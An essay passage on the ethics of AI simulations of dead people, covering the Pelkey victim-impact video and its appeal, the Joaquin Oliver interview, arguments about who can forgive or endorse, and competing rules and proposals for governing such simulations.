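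Wales was careful not to put two thoughts in her brother's mouth, but the judge, Todd Lang, attributed both to him. Lang knew that the family had written the script, since he told them that they had let Pelkey "speak from his heart, as you saw it". But he also called the video genuine and spoke of Pelkey's "obvious forgiveness of Mr. Horcasitas". He even drew a conclusion from the fact that the script didn't mention the sentence, remarking that he "didn't hear him asking for the maximum".

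Lang gave Horcasitas ten and a half years for manslaughter. Prosecutors had asked for nine and the defence for seven, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026), which quotes the later appeal decision. Lang acknowledged at the hearing that his sentence was "more than the State asked for". It was also the longest he could give, because prosecutors had alleged no aggravating factors.

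KVIA reported that the defence had no warning that the family would use AI and did not object at the hearing. Without an objection, the Arizona Court of Appeals would step in only for a fundamental error, meaning one serious enough to make the hearing unfair. Horcasitas argued that the video carried "undue emotional weight" and that such a lifelike imitation made invented statements seem authentic.

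The state replied that the video was reliable because Wales had been close to her brother and believed he would have said these things, and because they fitted a statement he had written himself, which another brother read out at the hearing. The family filed its own brief, and both it and the state argued that the video clearly credited Wales and was no different from other videos shown at sentencing, according to Mealey's *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (2026). The family's lawyer, Jessica Gattuso, had earlier pointed out that Arizona lets victims give their statements in any digital format, as Copper Courier reported.

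On 30 September 2026, three judges upheld the conviction in *State v. Horcasitas* but threw out the manslaughter sentence. They compared the AI video with photographs from *State v. Rose*, which the Arizona Supreme Court decided in 2013. The photographs, which showed a murdered police officer's children at his grave, had come close to being unfair. The judges thought the video went too far because the photographs recorded a real moment, while the video showed "the imaginings of the victim's sister". They wrote that it "erases the interpretive distance" between what a family believes a dead man would have said and his own voice.

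*Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge* (Gault, 2026) attributes the phrase "undue emotional weight" to the court, but the phrase was Horcasitas's. The judges did care about the video's effect on Lang, but the graveside photographs were also moving, and the Supreme Court had allowed them. The judges' main objection was that the video presented Wales's beliefs as her brother's own statement. They did not object to the real footage of Pelkey that the family had included.

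This reasoning about reliability is persuasive, but the finding that the video harmed Horcasitas is more doubtful. The video's message was one of forgiveness, which would normally help a defendant, and Lang had also heard ten people speak in person. Still, the video may have made Pelkey more vivid and his death seem worse. Wales had hoped for something like this. "Our goal was to make the judge cry," she said, in PetaPixel's *Slain Man’s AI-Generated Avatar Delivered a First-of-its-Kind Victim Statement in Court* (2025). The appeal judges admitted that they could not tell exactly how the video affected the sentence, but they had "no question it played a role", and Lang's own remarks support that conclusion.

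The new sentencing still had no date in early October. Gault reports that Lang will preside again and that Wales is prepared to read her brother's script aloud herself. "Chris's sentiment does not change," she said. "The delivery method will."

### Joaquin Oliver's interview

Joaquin Oliver was 17 when a gunman killed him and 16 other people at a school in Parkland, Florida, in 2018. On 4 August 2025, which would have been Oliver's 25th birthday, the former CNN presenter Jim Acosta published an interview with a simulation of Oliver that Oliver's parents had made. Acosta asked the simulation what had happened to Oliver and how it would solve gun violence, and it recommended "stronger gun control laws, mental health support and community engagement".

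Wales chose every word her simulated brother said, but a language model composed Joaquin's answer. His parents, Manuel and Patricia, supplied material about him and presumably agreed with the answer. A chatbot that wasn't simulating anyone would say roughly the same thing about gun violence, so viewers learned almost nothing about Joaquin from it. They still heard it as the opinion of a boy who had died in a school shooting, which gave it more force than the same sentence would have had from a chatbot.

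The answer may well have matched his views. When he was 12, he wrote a school letter defending background checks for gun buyers, and his parents later used his handwriting from it in a campaign. The letter is much better evidence of what he thought than the interview, and it is more interesting because he chose to make the argument himself. Acosta could have asked Manuel to read the letter aloud.

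Many critics were upset, and some pointed out that Acosta could have interviewed living survivors of the shooting. Manuel answered that the real problem was that someone had shot his son. He is right that the shooting is the worse problem, and he and Patricia have a stronger claim than almost anyone to campaign in Joaquin's name. But he also said the simulated Joaquin would start posting videos and gaining followers. Joaquin would then seem to take positions on laws and candidates that did not exist when he was alive, and his parents might not see every statement before the public did.

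### Accuracy and authority

Suppose Wales guessed perfectly, and her brother would have said every word of her script. The video would still not have been his statement. The philosopher J. L. Austin pointed out in the 1950s that people use some sentences to do things and not just to describe them. A bride who says "I do" at her wedding is getting married, whereas a friend who correctly predicts that she will say it has not married anybody. Testifying, forgiving, consenting and endorsing are similar. This suggests an argument against simulations that seem to do these things:

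1. Each of these acts counts only if the right person performs it or authorises someone else to.
2. A prediction of what a dead person would have said is not that person's act, however accurate it is.
3. So a simulation cannot testify, forgive, consent or endorse on behalf of someone who never authorised it to.

Medical decisions support the first step by showing that the authority to decide for someone doesn't come from guessing their wishes accurately. Relatives who decide for unconscious patients are wrong about what the patient would want about a third of the time, but they still have authority because the law or the patient gave it to them. A neighbour wouldn't have that authority even if they guessed right every time.

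The argument is strongest for testimony. Witnesses promise to tell the truth, answer questions about how they know, and risk punishment if they lie. Courts sometimes accept a dying victim's statement about who attacked them, but only if somebody heard it. A simulation of Pelkey could not report what he saw at the red light, because it would contain only what his family, the trial record or a language model supplied.

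Forgiveness raises a different difficulty, because many people feel that the only person who could forgive a murder is the victim, who is dead. In *The Sunflower*, Simon Wiesenthal recalls that when he was a prisoner of the Nazis, a dying SS man confessed to taking part in a massacre of Jews and asked him for forgiveness. Wiesenthal left without answering. A fellow prisoner later told him that he would have had no right to forgive on behalf of people who had not authorised him.

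Wales could have forgiven Horcasitas for what he did to her, but she said she wasn't ready to. Nobody had forgiven him for killing Pelkey, so the "obvious forgiveness" that moved Lang did not exist. Some philosophers, including Glen Pettigrove, think that people other than the victim can sometimes forgive a wrong. If they are right, Wales may have been able to forgive the killing itself as well as her own loss, but that forgiveness would still have been hers and not her brother's.

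The first step allows for simulations that the dead person authorised. People already do things that take effect after they die, such as leaving a house to a friend. A man who records "I forgive my brother" and asks his wife to play it at the funeral has forgiven his brother. An actor could also let a company choose advertisements for a simulation of her, much as living actors let their agents make some of these choices. The simulation would then have some authority to endorse a perfume she had never tried.

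Advance permission can give a simulation authority to endorse things, but probably not to forgive people. Forgiving someone usually involves giving up resentment. If a father never forgave his daughter, and his simulation decides ten years later that she has earned forgiveness, his resentment has not changed. He could have left a message saying that he would forgive her if she apologised to her mother, but then the model would only be delivering a decision he had made himself.

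Accuracy still matters. If there is a fact about what Pelkey would have said, "he would have forgiven you" may be true, and Horcasitas might be glad to hear it. But someone has to support that claim about Pelkey's character with evidence, and even if the claim is true, Horcasitas would be mistaken to think that Pelkey had forgiven him.

### Families who speak for their dead

Wales could reply that people have always spoken for the dead, sometimes in the first person. In 56 BC the Roman lawyer Cicero, defending a client in court, spoke as Appius Claudius the Blind, a statesman who had died some two centuries earlier, to scold Appius's descendant Clodia for her behaviour. Inscriptions on old gravestones are often written as if the person buried there were addressing passers-by. A widow who says "he'd have hated these flowers" also speaks for her husband, though not in his voice. If a sister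 may tell a judge what her brother believed, it seems arbitrary to stop her from having a simulation of him say it.

The appeal judges did not stop Wales from telling a judge this. Cicero's listeners could see that he was the one speaking, and could allow for his wish to win. When Wales speaks as herself, a judge can likewise consider how well she knew her brother and what she wants from the hearing. More than a year before the appeal decision, Simple Justice's *Using AI, Judge Considers Dead Victim Impact (Update)* (2025) suggested that the family could simply have said what they believed Pelkey would have said.

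That version might even have moved Lang more. A sister who says "I can't forgive this man, but my brother would have" is easier to believe because she is giving evidence against her own wishes. The video hid this conflict. Lang knew the family was angry, but the simulated Pelkey's message seemed to be his own, when it came from the same angry sister.

Wales also compares AI video to photography, which American courts took about 15 years and several major cases to accept. The comparison is a fair warning against rejecting something because it is new. But a photograph of Pelkey shows how he looked at a particular moment, and the court would probably treat a new technique for recording real events much as it treated the real footage. A better simulation would be no closer to a record, because Pelkey never made the speech.

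Lang's remarks are evidence against the view that the video had limited impact. Maura Grossman of the University of Waterloo, one of the experts who saw little wrong with the video in 2025, took that view in the NPR report that WBHM carried. Her reasons were that a judge would see it, not a jury, and that the family had not submitted it as evidence. Her view was reasonable, since judges have practice in setting emotion aside.

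### Labels and the third person

Pelkey's family disclosed in the first sentence of the video that it was artificial, but the appeal judges wrote that "no disclaimer could cure that error". They noted that the simulated Pelkey also called the video "a true representation" of who he was. Brown (2026), in *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer’s sentencing unfair*, likewise writes that the disclosure did not fix the problem of attributing Wales's statements to her brother.

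The opening sentence mentioned AI, Pelkey's picture and his voice, but not who had written the words. "Stacey Wales wrote this speech for her brother" would have been a better label, but Lang would have learned nothing new from it. He already knew that the family had made the video, and he still responded as if he had heard from Pelkey.

Experiments suggest that he isn't unusual. Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky showed people a faked video of someone confessing to wrongdoing and warned some of them that it was fake. The warnings helped, but many people still let the video influence their judgement of the person's guilt, including some who believed the warning.

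How much a label helps also depends on where the words came from. For Bourdain, the label "he wrote this in an email, and the voice is synthetic" would have given viewers nearly everything they needed. For Pelkey, a good label identifies the person who wrote the words, whom others can question. For Joaquin Oliver, an honest label would have to state that a language model composed the answer and that nobody knows whether he would have agreed, which would leave viewers who took it seriously little reason to care about the answer.

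Third-person mode answers more of the objection. "Chris believed in forgiveness" is a claim about Pelkey, so it doesn't imply that he is forgiving anyone now. It also prompts listeners to ask how the speaker knows, and if the speaker is Wales, they can ask her. If a chatbot generates the sentence, they need a source, either something Pelkey wrote or someone who heard him say it. Without a source, the third person only makes a guess sound researched.

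Using the third person instead of the first also matters less than it seems to. Several of the Boulder participants talked to the third-person narrator as if it were their dead relative. An advertisement in which a narrator says "Greta Garbo would have loved these bearings" would not make Garbo appear to have endorsed them, but it would still use her reputation to sell them, and the company would get most of the benefit of an endorsement.

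### Private forgiveness and public endorsement

Suppose Marta quarrelled with her brother Leo and refused to visit him before he died. She builds a persona model of him and asks it whether he is angry. It answers, "I forgive you." A year later she lets a town council candidate use the model in an advertisement, where the simulated Leo asks people to vote for the candidate. Leo left no instructions about either use. To set accuracy aside, assume the model is right about him both times. Leo was soft-hearted and would have forgiven his sister, and he always voted for the candidate's party.

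Leo neither forgave Marta nor endorsed the candidate, but the simulated forgiveness does much less harm. Marta is the only listener, she knows where the words came from, and she can properly conclude from them only that he would have forgiven her. That is true, and it may be all she needs. Li and Lan's interviewee who felt guilty about her grandmother found similar relief in talking to a simulation. It would be cruel to tell her that no forgiveness had taken place, unless she planned to rely on it for something more.

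Marta's refusal to visit Leo might also have hurt his wife. If Marta decided that she no longer owed his wife an apology because the simulated Leo had forgiven her, she would be using simulated forgiveness to settle what she owes a living person. The same would be true of a drunk driver who hears a simulation of the friend he killed say that everything is fine between them. Although the conversation is private, what he concludes from it matters to the friend's parents.

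Voters have less information than Marta does, since most of them did not know Leo and can't judge whether the simulation is accurate. People also learn more from an endorsement than what someone thinks. A real one would have shown that Leo chose to risk his reputation for this candidate, and many people who vote for a party would never appear in its advertisements. If newspapers later report that she took bribes, a living Leo could withdraw his support, but the simulated one will keep praising her until somebody takes the advertisement down.

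Joaquin Oliver's simulation serves both purposes. Manuel told Acosta that Patricia liked to hear it say "I love you, Mommy". She knows her son isn't speaking, and nobody else has to respond to the words. When the same system recommends gun laws to the public, people who disagree have to argue with a dead teenager or appear to attack him, and he can't tell them whether they have misunderstood his view. His parents can make the same case in their own names, as they have for years, and anyone who disagrees can answer them.

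## Which wishes should prevail when they conflict

Joaquin Oliver's parents agreed with each other, and nothing he had written contradicted them. In other families, somebody's wishes have to give way, and relatives can disagree about whose should prevail even when they know what everyone wants. Most disputes so far have concerned simulations that the dead person never asked for, but in Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska's invented case, Henry wanted a simulation of himself and his children did not.

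### A gift the children can't return

Henry, the dying man, secretly prepays a service called Stay for twenty years of a simulation of himself. He thinks it will be a good way to say goodbye to his children, Rebecca and Simon. A few days after the funeral, both get an email inviting them to talk to the simulation. Simon prefers to grieve in his own way and ignores it. Stay then sends him reminders, including emails composed by the simulated Henry. Rebecca finds the conversations comforting at first, but they begin to drain her, and she feels guilty about stopping because her father wanted them. After seeing a therapist and talking to Simon, she asks Stay to switch the simulation off, but the company refuses.

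Simon cannot put the simulation away like an unwanted present, because it keeps sending him messages. Nowaczyk-Basińska told the University of Cambridge that the rights of people who use a simulation need as much protection as the rights of the person it represents.

Much of the conflict comes from the way Stay built its product. The company could stop the emails, close Rebecca's access and store the model until the grandchildren are old enough to decide for themselves. That would serve Henry's main purpose and require very little of his children. But if Rebecca can't bear the model to exist at all, somebody would still have to choose between her wishes and her father's.

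### Four rules

People could settle such conflicts by one of these rules:

1. **Instructions first.** If the dead person left an instruction about a use, follow it, whether it forbids the use or demands it. If they left none, do what the evidence suggests they would have chosen.
2. **The estate decides.** Whoever holds the dead person's rights decides every use. The dead person's instructions and the mourners' needs are advice, which the estate may ignore.
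3. **Welfare first.** Do whatever will leave the bereaved people best off over time. The dead person's wishes and the estate's income count only through their effects on those people.
4. **Refusals as limits.** Never do what the dead person clearly refused. Treat anything they asked for as a request, and let any living person decline contact. Within those limits, weigh the mourners' needs, the evidence of what the dead person would have wanted and the estate's interests.

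The best argument for putting the dead person's instructions first is that the simulation speaks as that person, who is the only party unable to object later. Rebecca can complain, see a therapist or hire a lawyer, but Henry had to say what he wanted in advance. The rule also lets people plan. But Henry didn't bear the burden of those twenty years, and he couldn't know how Rebecca would feel after one year. The fact that families obey burdensome wills gives the rule little support, because an heir can usually turn down an inheritance, and no court would make Rebecca spend her evenings with a person her father had chosen for her.

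The case for letting the estate decide is mostly practical. A provider with millions of users can't investigate every family, but it can check an executor's papers. An executor can also respond to events the dead person never foresaw, such as the provider's bankruptcy. The main objection is that an executor may act as an owner who wants a fee rather than as a trustee for the dead person. The rule also determines who may sign but gives that person no guidance. Henry's executor might be Rebecca or a bank, and neither would know from the appointment whether to keep the model running.

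The welfare rule is persuasive because Rebecca can suffer and Henry, who is dead, can't. People who doubt that the dead can be harmed will find it hard to see why his plan should outweigh her exhaustion. But under the same rule, Ruth's letter counts for nothing once her son is unhappy enough, and he is the one who reports how unhappy he is. The rule also depends on predictions about grief that nobody can yet make well, and when two mourners need opposite things, someone has to compare their suffering.

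The limits rule relies on the difference between refusing and demanding. Ruth's refusal takes one option away from her son, who still has her letters, her voicemails and his own memories. Henry's demand takes up his children's time and attention for as long as it lasts. Similarly, people can refuse to sit for a portrait, but they can't oblige their children to look at one every day.

Henry could try to get round this by writing "I refuse to let anyone switch me off". One way to tell a refusal from a demand is to ask whether everyone could obey it by doing nothing. Nobody has to do anything to leave Ruth unsimulated, but someone has to pay for servers and maintain software to keep Henry running, so his sentence is a demand even though he words it as a refusal.

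A better objection is that the rule provides no method for weighing, so two sensible relatives can agree on all the limits and still reach opposite conclusions within them. The rule can also hold a son to his mother's refusal when she might have withdrawn it if she had seen how desperate he was. Supporters can make an exception for refusals based on a mistake, but a relative who wants a simulation can then argue that any such exception applies.

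### What the published proposals would allow

Öhman and Floridi's *An Ethical Framework for the Digital Afterlife Industry* makes the strictest of the main proposals. It compares a dead person's data to a corpse, treating the messages and posts they leave behind as the remains of an "informational human body", closer to a part of the person than to a possession. The International Council of Museums requires its members to treat human remains with dignity, which does not depend on being aware of anything. A company that followed similar rules could not use a dead person's data solely to make money, even if the next of kin agreed.

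Öhman and Floridi would require firms that simulate the dead, at a minimum, to tell customers how their data might appear after death and to keep a simulation from becoming radically different from the one the customer signed up for. Firms would also have to accept only the customer's own data, which rules out simulating a dead relative or friend.

This is close to putting instructions first and treating silence as refusal, but it is stricter. Even if a woman told her sister "use my messages however you like", the sister would still be uploading someone else's data. The requirement about radical change also covers providers' ongoing software updates, which consent forms usually miss. Within five years, these updates may make a customer's chatbot much more sophisticated and much better at selling things.

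The comparison with a corpse works less well for private messages, because two people wrote them. The conversations on Ruth's son's phone contain his words as well as hers. He also isn't displaying her to strangers, as a museum would. The museum rules are a sensible model for a company with thousands of dead people's files, but rather burdensome for a son. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska reject the ban partly because providers would find it hard to check whether the dead person had consented. That is a good reason to doubt that the ban would work, but it doesn't show that simulating someone without consent is acceptable.

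They propose mutual consent instead, where both the person who supplies the data and the people meant to talk to the simulation should agree. Stay would have had to ask Rebecca and Simon before the simulated Henry sent them anything. Simulations of private people would also be barred from social media and from sending notifications outside their own platform, so nobody would come across a simulation of a dead relative by accident.

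Mutual consent resembles the limits rule because either side can refuse, but in practice it protects the living better than the dead. Simon can refuse by not clicking on a link. For a dead person who can no longer answer, the provider would only prompt the customer to think about that person's wishes. Ruth's son could read such a prompt, remember her letter and carry on. A provider that hasn't seen the letter may be unable to do more.

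The philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm proposed a more general test in 2024, which Tech Policy Press describes. Their "minimally viable permissibility principle" covers digital duplicates, meaning partial AI copies of real people, living or dead. Making and using a duplicate is permissible if five conditions hold:

- the person gave informed consent, and it still stands
- the duplicate does at least some good
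- people who meet it know what it is
- someone has taken reasonable steps against the risks
- the situation doesn't call for the real person

The five conditions are together sufficient for a duplicate to be permissible, but Danaher and Nyholm don't claim that each is necessary, so a duplicate that fails one might still be permissible for some other reason. Creating a duplicate might also be a bad idea even if it meets all five.

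Danaher and Nyholm want consent to be ongoing, so that people can withdraw it and must be asked again before any new use. A dead person can't withdraw consent or be asked again, so the principle most clearly covers uses they approved while alive, and a large software upgrade might go beyond what they approved. For people who never agreed, Danaher and Nyholm suggest a waiting period, perhaps as long as copyright lasts after death. Like the limits rule, this approach requires a use to satisfy the dead person's wishes before anyone weighs its benefits and risks, but it doesn't treat silence alone as permission.

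Their condition about the real person is a useful addition. If a husband is too busy to hear about his wife's day and sends a duplicate to listen, he hasn't given her what she wanted from him. The condition is harder to apply after a death, because a widow can't have the real husband. If it excluded every conversation she would rather have with him, it would exclude nearly all of them. It makes more sense for acts that only he could perform, such as forgiving her.

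Spitale and Germani set the most conditions. They consider a simulation ethical only if the person made an informed decision to have it before death and the people who use it also agree. It must draw only on material the person provided for the purpose, make clear that it is artificial, serve remembrance or grief rather than commerce or politics, and stay private. The heirs or executors can change, pause or permanently retire it, while the provider acts as a custodian with duties to both sides. This combines two rules, since the dead person decides whether the simulation exists and the estate decides what happens to it. Henry's simulation would meet the condition that he decide before death but fail the one that its users agree, and his heirs could end it despite the contract.

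They also want the system to preserve the dead person, with no new memories and no development beyond what that person set out. Applied strictly, this would exclude most of what a language model does, including many of the replies that moved the Boulder participants. Their list is best read as describing a very safe simulation. If a family's simulation misses one item, the family has a reason to look more closely at the simulation but hasn't necessarily done anything wrong.

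None of these proposals treats a mourner's need as enough by itself, and they allow different answers for different uses of the same person's data. According to Spitale and Germani's summary, Hurshman, Voinea and colleagues go further in *Ethics of ‘digital duplicates’ or AI simulations of real people* by tying the safeguards to the context, such as teaching, mourning or medical decisions.

### Where a dead person stands in developers' rules

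Someone who simulates a parent with a general chatbot may never have heard of these proposals, but the rules of the company that trained the model affect them directly. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), in its October version, describes how the company's models should behave and ranks instructions by who gives them. Fixed rules come first, followed by OpenAI's other instructions, those of developers who build products on the model, those of users, and finally default guidelines. Quoted text has no authority unless someone higher in the ranking gives it some.

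OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, including care and faithfulness to human intent, on 29 October 2026, according to *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) judges that the order of authority is fundamentally the same as before.

Suppose Ruth's son pastes her letter into ChatGPT and tells it to answer as her. Under the 2025 ranking, the sentence in it that forbids a simulation is quoted text, so the model has no duty to obey it. If he added "respect whatever she asked for", the model would have to follow her wishes, but only because he told it to. He could cancel that in his next message, since a later instruction replaces an earlier one of the same rank. A company that runs a memorial app could protect her better by writing her refusal into its own instructions. Developers outrank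 users, so her son could not override those instructions from inside the app.

Ruth gives no instructions in this ordering, but she might still count as someone to consider. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected. That clearly includes a daughter who doesn't want to hear the simulation, but it includes Ruth only if something can still benefit or harm the dead. Mowshowitz also notes that the fixed rules now put more emphasis on not exposing private personal information, which could protect a secret Ruth had kept if OpenAI applies it to the dead.

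Mowshowitz also quotes a passage about users who might change their minds. The model may help them reflect, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of their decision as one they have made. By the same reasoning, it shouldn't treat a simulated mother's statement that she is glad to exist as the real mother's decision. OpenAI's 2023 rules on imitating people didn't give Ruth a veto either, since they allowed a simulation without consent if it was labeled.

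Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models has a similar structure. Claude takes instructions from Anthropic, operators (the businesses that build products on it) and users. It should treat instructions in a document that a user shares as information, not as orders. It should never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks, which matters for a confused mourner. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's reliance on rules. A model that uses its own judgment might hesitate because of Ruth's letter or gently raise the letter with her son, but he would still be the one giving the instructions.

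Neither company's ordering matches any of the four rules. Both rank the living user's requests first, and users often ask for things that don't help them.

### One family under four rules

Miriam wrote gardening columns for forty years. Before she died, she wrote to her executor, an old colleague named Paul, that nobody was to copy her voice. She didn't mention text, but she had once turned down a ghostwriter, telling her publisher that her name went only on sentences she had written herself.

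Miriam's son Daniel broke off contact with her for two years, until the last month of her life. He wants to talk to a simulation of her every day and ask it whether she forgave him. Her daughter Clara wants nothing to do with one. A publisher has offered Paul £40,000 for exclusive rights to a subscription chatbot that would answer gardening questions as Miriam, and would pay more for a version with her voice. While sorting her papers, Paul finds an undated, unfinished letter to Daniel that begins "I'm not angry any more".

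| | Instructions first | The estate decides | Welfare first | Refusals as limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building it | A tool that quotes her, but probably no new sentences | Paul's choice, and the exclusive offer is a reason to refuse | A short trial for Daniel, away from Clara | Private text for Daniel, quoting her where possible |
| Copying her voice | No | Paul's choice | Not on present evidence | No |
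| "Did you forgive me?" | Show Daniel the letter | Paul decides whether Daniel sees the letter | Show him the letter, with someone there to support him | Show him the letter, with no verdict in her name |
| Licensing | Only her own published words | Yes, if Paul wants the fee | Only if it leaves the children better off overall | Only her own published words |
| Ending it | When she would probably have wanted it to end | Whenever Paul chooses | When it stops helping | Whenever Daniel chooses, or after long disuse |

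The instructions rule and the limits rule require different levels of certainty about Miriam's wishes when deciding whether to build the simulation. Her remark about the ghostwriter is some evidence that she would have disliked a chatbot writing as her, but she was talking about print, so it is hardly a clear refusal of a private conversation with her son. The instructions rule requires only a best guess, which is probably that she would have objected. Under the limits rule, the remark counts against Daniel's plan but doesn't forbid it. The decision would be close under either rule, and a daily habit with no end date would be harder to defend than a few weeks of use.

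Miriam's ban on copying her voice doesn't settle whether she would have objected to other kinds of copy. She may have considered every kind and minded only that one, or she may have heard only of voice cloning. Paul's reason for refusing is unrelated to her wishes. The publisher wants exclusive rights, and a free private version might breach the contract. Paul would have trouble enforcing a refusal anyway, since Daniel has his mother's messages on his own phone.

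Nobody following these rules today has a good reason to clone Miriam's voice, except Paul if he wants the higher fee. But only the instructions rule and the limits rule give a secure basis for refusing. If a careful trial found that cloned voices eased severe grief, the welfare rule would start to favour cloning hers, whatever she had written. A large enough offer might change Paul's mind sooner, though he would refuse any offer if he acted as a trustee.

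The rules come closest to agreeing about forgiveness, because the letter in Paul's files is better evidence than anything a model could produce. A simulation built from Daniel's phone would contain nothing from it. The letter isn't conclusive, since Miriam may have stopped writing because she changed her mind. Spitale and Germani raise a related doubt about the Pelkey video, arguing that dying might have changed Pelkey's outlook in ways that no earlier data could capture. So the most the model should tell Daniel is that his mother began a letter saying she was no longer angry, and never finished it.

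Without the letter, the two rules would give different answers. The welfare rule might let the model simply say "I forgave you" if that helped Daniel and he was unlikely to learn that nobody knew whether she had. The limits rule would let the model describe how Miriam usually treated people who had hurt her, but not say she had forgiven him, because only she could decide that.

The rules differ most on licensing, because Paul can accept the money on behalf of the estate without having to hear the result. Under the welfare rule, the money counts as a benefit to Daniel and Clara if they inherit it. The effect on Clara also counts, since she can avoid her brother's phone but not advertisements in which her mother recommends a fertiliser. A search tool that returned passages from Miriam's published columns would avoid most of the trouble, because it would use no voice and put no new sentences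 under her name. The publisher would probably pay less for it, which matters under the estate rule if Paul mainly wants the fee.

None of the rules makes Clara take part, but under the instructions rule this is only because Miriam never asked for her to be included. If Miriam had left orders, as Henry did, for a simulation to write to both children every Sunday, the instructions rule would send Clara the messages. That rule protects Miriam's refusals better than the others do, but it also burdens Clara more when Miriam demands something. The limits rule protects Miriam's refusals without imposing her demands on Clara, which is the best reason to prefer it in this family.

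### Ending a simulation

Rebecca asked Stay to deactivate the model, but she may only have needed to leave. Leaving, pausing and deleting affect different people, so they call for different permissions.

Anyone should be able to stop using a simulation at once, without giving a reason, and hear nothing further from it. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska want providers to plan for this, and they distinguish it from retiring the simulation. In their example, Bianca can delete her account to stop hearing advertisements from her simulated grandmother, but she can't stop the company from keeping the simulation.

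Deletion is simplest when one person built a private simulation and nobody else uses it. Daniel could delete his without asking Clara or Paul, and Clara shouldn't be able to delete it merely because she dislikes it. When several relatives share a simulation, a provider could pause it for whoever asks, warn the others and delete it only if nobody wants to continue. Deleting a simulation needn't mean deleting the letters and recordings used to make it, which even a relative who hates the simulation may treasure.

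Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska also suggest automatically retiring simulations after a period of disuse, and mention Google's policy of deleting accounts after at least two inactive years. Two years seems reasonable for a chatbot that a mourner made and then forgot. It is too short for Henry's, because a grandchild who was four when he died couldn't sensibly decide about it for more than a decade. A simulation made for particular people could be stored but switched off until they are adults and have had a chance to decide.

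Sometimes a refusal is discovered after the simulation is already in use. If Paul found a second letter in which Miriam also forbade text, the limits rule would require Daniel to stop, even after months of daily conversations. Stopping that afternoon might feel like losing her again. A few last sessions with a therapist present would go against her wishes for a little longer, but they would be easier to justify than either ignoring the letter or cutting him off at once. The sessions would need a fixed end date so that they didn't continue indefinitely.

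Providers end simulations too, by going bankrupt or dropping a product. They should give notice and return the source material in a format people can open without their software. Daniel would still have his messages, but Henry's recordings might exist only on Stay's servers.

Hollanek told the University of Cambridge that a digital funeral or another ceremony could help people retire a simulation with dignity. Bianca would have liked that, because she wanted to say goodbye to the simulated Laura and the app gave her no way to do it. A provider that earns its money from subscriptions might be tempted to use the model to plead for another month, so it should keep the model out of the farewell. The last message Bianca reads could be one that Laura sent her while she was alive.
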